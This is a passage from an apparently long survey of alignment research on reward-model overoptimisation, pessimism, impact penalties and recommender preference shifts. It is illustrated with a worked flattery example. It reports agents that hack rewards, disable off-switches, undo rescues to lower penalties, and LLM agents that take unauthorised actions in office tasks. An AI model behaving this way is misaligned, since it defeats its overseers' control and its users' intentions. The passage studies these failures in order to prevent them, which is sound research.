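- average disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J

Adding models shrinks the individual errors but not the shared error, which the disagreement between models does not reflect at all. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent ones would, and no number of them can do better than two independent ones.

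Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives an extravagantly flattering reply a score of 0.95. The reply may be worth 0.95, or it may be worth −1, in which case every model is wrong by 1.95. The scores are the same either way, so the developer needs an outside measure of value. Noise in that measure looks exactly like an error that the models share, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

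*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble of reward models with a shared bias still converges, but to the policy that suits the biased average reward. For example, five reward models trained on thumbs-up ratings would all learn that people like flattery.

Disagreement among the *raters* would be no better as a warning. The variance of a yes-or-no rating is r(1 − r), which is 0.24 for frank advice, 0.16 for mild flattery and 0.05 for extravagant flattery. An assistant that avoided replies that raters disagree about would therefore avoid frank advice first.

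*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two penalties, one for disagreement among simulated raters and one for disagreement among the agent's own estimates. In a small grid world, an ordinary agent kept returning to trap squares that gave points instead of going to the goal. With the penalties, visits to the traps fell by 93.6%, but the average reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Singha expects a low reward, since the traps had supplied most of the points. But reaching the goal gave 10 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent with the penalties seldom reached it.

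### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A system can also be uncertain whether its designer chose the right reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava, and she tests it on maps of grass and dirt.

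The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward that worked well where she tested it:

P(stated reward, given the intended one) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the behaviour it produces in the test environment)

Here β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated reward which rewards she may have intended. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour on maps without lava, so her choice doesn't show which one she intended. The robot then samples several of the rewards she may have intended and picks the path that does best under the least favourable ones.

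Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation, on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that took its reward literally often drove through the lava, whereas the uncertain robot largely avoided it. The uncertain robot's approach also worked when it received 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a terrain label. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The uncertain robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to tell where the stated reward was unreliable.

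This approach can sometimes correct a biased proxy. Suppose the assistant's developer chose the thumbs-up rate with only replies A, B and C in mind. Maximising it would have produced the warm reply, whose true value of 0.70 is close to the best available. A reward that punished flattery would have worked equally well on those replies, so the assistant would be unsure of the value of both kinds of flattery and would avoid them, however many users had liked them. But if those replies had included flattery, the assistant would take the choice of the thumbs-up rate as evidence that the developer wanted flattery.

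Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of designers with systematic biases to future work. They also point out that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask its designer follow-up questions.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to everything an agent believes about the world. Their idealised agent considers many possible models of how the world works and updates the probability of each from experience. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those models, and picks the plan for which this is highest.

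On its own, such an agent would hardly try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. At each step it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the reward of doing what the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate for acting on its own by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that it defers less and less often.

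Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that isn't too hard to recognise, there is a model that matches reality until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until the event happens, no experience can count against this model. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the model into account, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. In later work with Bengio, Cohen used similar reasoning to show how an unprecedented event could make an *imitator* dangerous.

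The required β can be extreme. The risk that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model of the world, and c is the probability of the zero-reward model relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is one in a million, the formula guarantees a risk below 1% only if β is within one ten-billionth of 1. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would raise w and relax this requirement.

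Nobody can compute this agent's decisions for a realistic range of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide to practical approximations. The guarantee also blocks beneficial events that have no precedent. It offers little protection against flattery, because a mentor who flatters one user in a hundred has already set a precedent.

### Pessimistic reward models

Three recent papers test practical versions of pessimism on language models. All three evaluate the results with benchmarks or other language models, and none measures the effect on real users.

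Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model itself. They start with an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimise

(its score for best-of-n replies − its score for ordinary replies) + β × its error in predicting people's preferences

The first part lowers the scores of any replies that currently exploit the model. The second part prevents this when the preference data support the score.

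The researchers tested this on summarising text with Pythia-1b, a very small language model. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often Qwen preferred Pythia's summary.

| Method | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 replies | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |
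| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, and pessimism prevented this. The pessimistic model moved much further from its starting point than the model trained with the usual penalty (a KL divergence of 114 against 9), so distance alone did not ruin the summaries. But the pessimistic model beat the usual method by only 0.6 percentage points. In best-of-n selection, the advantage of pessimism was also smaller, at 2.6 points, when the system chose from 128 replies.

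Xu and colleagues also trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Their method scored 98.3%, and the next best scored 95.0%. The same language model supplied the training preferences and the final scores, so the scores could not reflect a standard that was missing from the preferences. The test therefore measured only how well the method handles estimation error.

### Penalising unfamiliar replies

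*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism when the system selects a reply. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical replies. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar replies, so the method subtracts its error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward.

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions with known answers, choosing from up to 512 replies. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy for any number of replies, then the accuracy for 512.

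| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced overoptimisation on GSM8K. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem first among 1,000 replies, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The model scored detail above correctness, so pessimism helped with a biased proxy. This worked because the misleading replies were also unusual, like the extravagant flattery in the five-reply example. The laundry answer also ignored the required format, which made it easier to recognise as atypical.

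On the two harder tests, the system did best when it chose the most familiar reply without using the reward model, which is close to imitating the base policy, including any flattery in its replies.

Larger versions of the small network reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but, unexpectedly, selected slightly worse replies, because they could also reproduce its representations of unfamiliar replies. A network trained to match random features instead of the reward model's own did much worse, with a final accuracy of at most 74.9% on GSM8K.

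### A guarantee without a reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) make DPO pessimistic by dividing the pairs into separate sets and training one copy of the model on each.

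The combined system gives each reply the lowest probability any copy gives it, apart from an adjustment for differences in scale, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. To produce a reply, the system draws one from a single copy and sometimes rejects it. If that copy gives the reply a probability of 20% and the lowest probability from any copy is 5%, the system keeps the reply a quarter of the time. The large-scale experiments used a faster approximation that combines the copies one word fragment at a time.

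On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, models trained with ordinary DPO improved for a few rounds and then got worse. With enough copies, usually two or three, the pessimistic version improved and then levelled off. At its best, the pessimistic version beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. The stronger of two existing methods for limiting overoptimisation reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Too many copies made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each copy had less data to learn from.

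The accompanying theorem limits how far the system can fall short of any policy chosen for comparison. The limit depends on how well the data cover that policy. For a policy that always gives the same reply, the coverage figure is 1 divided by that reply's share of the data. This is 3.3 for frank advice and 100 for extravagant flattery. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the worst-covered policy, so its coverage figure is 100 whatever the comparison. For the pessimistic version, the figure is 3.3 when the comparison is frank advice, so other things being equal, it needs about a thirtieth as much data for the same guarantee.

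Barla and colleagues prove this only for a finite list of prompts and replies. Their limit on the shortfall grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible replies, so it is far too loose to be useful for a real language model. They also measure the shortfall by the reward behind the raters' choices, so if the raters prefer extravagant flattery, the theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the system will earn nearly as much approval as one that always flatters them.

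## Can a system be made to limit its impact on the world and on its users?

Pessimism steers a system away from options that people have seldom rated, but it doesn't limit how much a well-rated option can change the world or the user. An *impact penalty* lowers the reward when the system changes either one relative to some baseline. Designers then don't have to list every accident in advance. For example, the same general penalty might discourage a robot from breaking vases while it carries a box across a room, and a program from deleting the user's files while it removes a virus.

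Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets how much that matters. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and a poor choice of either gives the system new reasons to behave badly.

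### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which an agent moves. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. With most of the measures they tried, the penalised agent therefore took the dish off the belt on its way to the goal, although this got it there no faster. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

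The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With this baseline, many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. For the same reason, an assistant rewarded when a user gives up smoking could lower its penalty by tempting the user to start again.

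*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will destroy it two steps later, the calculation simulates what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compares the results.

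This still depends on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car would carry no penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but they say it is hard to define one that works for every task. For a recommender, doing nothing could similarly mean showing an empty screen, the newest posts or a random selection, and the same recommendation would have a different measured impact in each case.

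### What to measure

The simplest measure of impact is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In a third grid, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to a spot from which the agent can still move it. Neither push can be undone exactly, so both get the same penalty, and the agent took the short route with every baseline.

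*Relative reachability* asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In the basic version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Once a box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so pushing it there carries a larger penalty.

This measure can give little weight to repeated damage. Ten vases, each intact or broken, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Breaking one vase rules out the half in which it is intact, so d is 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves a single arrangement, and d is 0.999. Although d rises with each broken vase, the second adds only 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent that has broken nine has little reason to spare the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could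 reduce this problem but would require somebody to supply the weights.

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline performed close to the best possible in all three grids. The researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and they tracked whether each state could be reached from every other, which is impractical in much larger environments. They also tuned the penalty separately for each grid, trying eight values of β and keeping the one that did best on the designer's true objective, v. A developer who can't observe v can't tune the penalty this way.

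### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), the total reward it could earn by taking action a now and pursuing that goal from then on. It then maximises

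reward(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

The reasoning is that spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers intended. If the agent keeps its ability to pursue other goals, the designers can correct its reward later without much loss. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the intended one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in their gridworlds.

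AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, so an agent about to be switched off would gain ability by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five grids, each with a different side effect to avoid.

| Version | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a delivery |
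|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Avoids |
| AUP | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids |
| AUP, losses only | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |

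The researchers credit AUP's lead over relative reachability to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two changes. The successful version of AUP had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, still disabled the off-switch, because the benefit appears only some steps later.

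*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and judged that both methods needed more research before use in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game with billions of possible states, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Green cells are bystanders, and disturbing them counts as a side effect.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without the penalty.

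| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes nearly every goal harder, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But the benefit varied a lot. In two of the tasks, agents trained with a cruder penalty on the number of changed cells caused fewer side effects, though they earned less reward, and when cells appeared at random they usually earned none. Side effects also tended to increase as the researchers trained the agent on more varied environments. When they raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

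### AUP on a feed

Suppose a feed earns clicks from the item it shows now, and its three auxiliary goals are to serve the same user news, music and sport later. If it shows nothing now, it could later earn 5 from each goal, or 15 in total, so the penalty is divided by 15. A neutral item hardly changes these later earnings. An outrage item changes them by making the user want more news and less interested in music and sport.

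| Item | Clicks | News | Music | Sport | Total change | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | **0.98** |
| Outrage | 1.5 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 | **1.23** | 0.97 |

The feed shows the outrage item at λ = 0.5 and the neutral item at λ = 1, switching at about 0.97. It shows nothing only when λ is above 50, so the developer has a wide range of weights to choose from. The feed avoids the outrage item because it changes the user so much, which means nobody has to decide that outrage is bad.

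Slow changes are harder to stop. Suppose a mildly angry item earns 1.1 clicks, raises the prospects for news by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. Twenty such items change the user as much as the outrage item did, so the total penalty is the same, 0.53 at λ = 1, but they earn 22 clicks instead of 1.5. After the penalty they score 21.5, compared with 19.6 for twenty neutral items. λ would have to exceed 15 for the neutral items to score higher.

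The inaction baseline would detect this drift, because it compares the user at every step with someone who never saw the feed. The penalties then add up to 5.6, and the angry items score 16.4. Twenty neutral items still score about 19.6 if their small effects cancel out. But this baseline also brings back offsetting. If a user discovers jazz through the feed, the feed can lower its later penalties by making them lose interest in jazz.

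### Penalising changes in users' tastes

AUP penalises a change in the user only through its effect on how much reward the feed can obtain. Carroll and colleagues propose penalising the change in tastes itself, which they want developers to estimate before releasing a system. Their simulation showed how long-run training can push users towards tastes that are easier to serve.

A developer can infer users' tastes from what they were shown and what they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a guess about the user's current tastes. A fixed rule, under which people are more likely to choose items that match their tastes, turns that guess into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices people made. The developer can then simulate a new recommender by letting it pick items, predicting the user's choice, adding that choice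 to the history and repeating.

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. It predicted tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how tastes changed, even when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong rule for how people choose. It also predicted how tastes would develop under a recommender that was not in its training data.

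The next step is to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad ones. They list a few *safe shifts* that they trust not to do much harm, and treat anything far from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, meaning the tastes a user would develop if the recommendations were random. The system then maximises

engagement under current tastes + ν₁ × engagement under initial tastes + ν₂ × engagement under natural tastes

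where all three terms judge the same recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. A feed that turns a music lover into someone who reads only politics gets full credit for political articles in the first term, but little in the other two.

The table shows results for systems trained on long-run engagement, with equal weights on the three terms. The last column is for a system trained only on the network's simulated users, as a real company might prefer.

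| Recommendations judged by | No penalty | With penalty | With penalty, trained on the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Natural tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 15.52 |

The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to the safe shifts. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which the researchers call slight but a company would notice. The rise in the sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the system was trained to raise it. The last column is more encouraging, since it shows that the system lost little by learning from estimated tastes.

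The learned model evaluated systems without a penalty less accurately. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for one of them, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised system higher, and a correct ranking is enough to choose between the two. But the unpenalised system had been trained on the same model and may have learned to exploit its errors. All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues expect real people's tastes to change in more complex ways, for instance as their beliefs about the world change.

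### When is it legitimate to change a user?

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind this penalty promising but the execution lacking, because some people welcome the way a recommender changes them. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A food feed that gradually helped with this would be penalised for departing from both safe shifts. It would incur no penalty if it never mentioned mushrooms, even though the user would be left with a dislike they don't want. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to learn users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

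People also care about how they change. Ashton and Franklin distinguish self-development, which a person chooses and pursues by gaining knowledge or experience, from manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes their preferences without permission. Manipulation doesn't have to be secret in their account, since a person can see how a technique works and still fall for it.

A good teacher also changes what a pupil enjoys, and many pupils enrol for that reason. AUP doesn't distinguish this kind of influence from manipulation. Suppose the feed could also show an introduction to jazz, which earns 1.2 clicks and raises the prospects for music from 5 to 9. At λ = 1 it scores 0.93, less than the neutral item. If the penalty counted only losses, the jazz item would incur no penalty, and at λ = 2 it would beat both the neutral item (0.99) and the outrage item (0.97). But AUP measures what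 the *feed* can achieve, and a user who can't put the phone down is easier to serve with news, music and sport alike. A penalty only on losses would therefore also permit a feed that made people compulsive.

The five replies show the same difficulty in an assistant. Suppose the user with the weak business plan has a 60% chance of quitting their job without advice, and the penalty is λ times the change in that probability.

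| Reply | Thumbs-up rate, r | Chance of quitting | Change | True value, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank advice | 0.60 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B: evasive answer | 0.30 | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |
| C: warm, with warnings | 0.70 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| D: mild flattery | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| E: extravagant flattery | 0.95 | 90% | 0.30 | −1.00 |

A system that maximises the penalised score gives extravagant flattery up to λ = 0.75, mild flattery up to λ = 5 and the evasive answer above that. It never gives either of the two good replies, because mild flattery is more popular than both and has less impact. A large enough penalty prevents the worst outcome, but it also counts against frank advice, which helps this user by changing their mind.

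A different baseline would solve this. Suppose the user would quit with a probability of only 20% if they knew all the relevant facts, and the system compares each reply with that probability. Frank advice then has no impact, and the evasive answer has an impact of 0.40. The system gives the warm reply once λ exceeds 0.42 and frank advice once λ exceeds 1. But a developer who knew what each user would decide if fully informed would already know most of v. Carroll and colleagues ran into the same obstacle. They ideally wanted to define a natural shift as the one an all-knowing user with full control over their own development would undergo. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they used random recommendations instead.

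Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone could ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn people about a film's content before they watch it. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are fairly stable, so a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants to eat now, but not their wish to be healthy. They concede that a system could try to change the meta-preferences first and then obtain consent honestly. They leave open how easy that would be, and they report no experiments.

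### Useful work that needs large effects

A cook can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty to a strict ban, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Suppose breaking a vase saves the agent time worth 1, an omelette is worth 50, and each act has an impact of 0.1. If the penalty is β times the impact, any β between 10 and 500 protects the vase and allows the omelette.

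That range is wide because the reward for the useful act is so much larger. The range shrinks or disappears when the proxy overrates the harmful act. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something effective, so that the agent is never less cautious than necessary. For the five replies, this procedure would move the assistant from evasion to mild flattery, and a developer watching the thumbs-up rate would think the assistant had become effective.

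The penalty can also stop the agent from completing a harmless task. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else. Reaching the goal therefore counted as the largest possible impact, and the agent never did so when λ was above 1. Penalising gains in what the agent can achieve makes useful change even harder, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, but without that penalty the agent may disable its off-switch.

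*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains more precisely what such penalties are for. The thesis describes a game in which a person reveals the real goal only after an AI agent has begun to act. Until then, the agent does best by keeping its expected performance high across all the goals the person might plausibly reveal. Turner also proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being switched off. He says the work offers no method that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

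### Language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit only simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require observing the state of the world, and advanced agents work in environments too large and open-ended for that.

Language models could in principle supply the missing description. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models listing the states, actions and consequences. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran without errors, but only 28 matched the researchers' own model exactly. The average agreement score was 0.37 out of 1. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since the score also drops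 when a formal model divides a situation more finely than the researchers' model does. Still, a penalty calculated from a formal model that leaves out a person or an option will miss any harm to that person or loss of that option.

There is some evidence that the idea carries over. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports that a penalty inspired by AUP substantially reduced ethical violations in text-based games while preserving the reward.

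Other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models a text version of the box puzzle without mentioning side effects. Each model's hidden score was 6 to 10 points below the score it could see, a gap the researchers don't consider large. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which was meant. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a test of task success alone would have missed these errors. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% between models. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes, however trivial, and doesn't measure harm.

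Developers of such agents are trying a simpler test than relative reachability. They check whether a particular action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) scores each call to an external tool between 0 and 1. A call scores highest if another call can reverse it, lower if the agent can only partly compensate for it, and 0 if it uses something up or affects the outside world. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), POLAR rejects calls that score below a threshold. The threshold is fixed, so a large reward can't outweigh a low score.

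In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label every tool by its effect and require the agent to get the user's confirmation before using a destructive one. Qwen3-4B at first took 94 unconfirmed destructive actions in 498 office tasks, and took none after training on example conversations. But the habit carried over only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, because the model had learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general.

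In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm changes with the user before making them reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also lowered the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Confirmation also protects users only from changes they would refuse. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because recipients cannot unread it. A flattering reply cannot be unread either, but a user asked whether they would like to hear that their business plan is brilliant will probably say yes.
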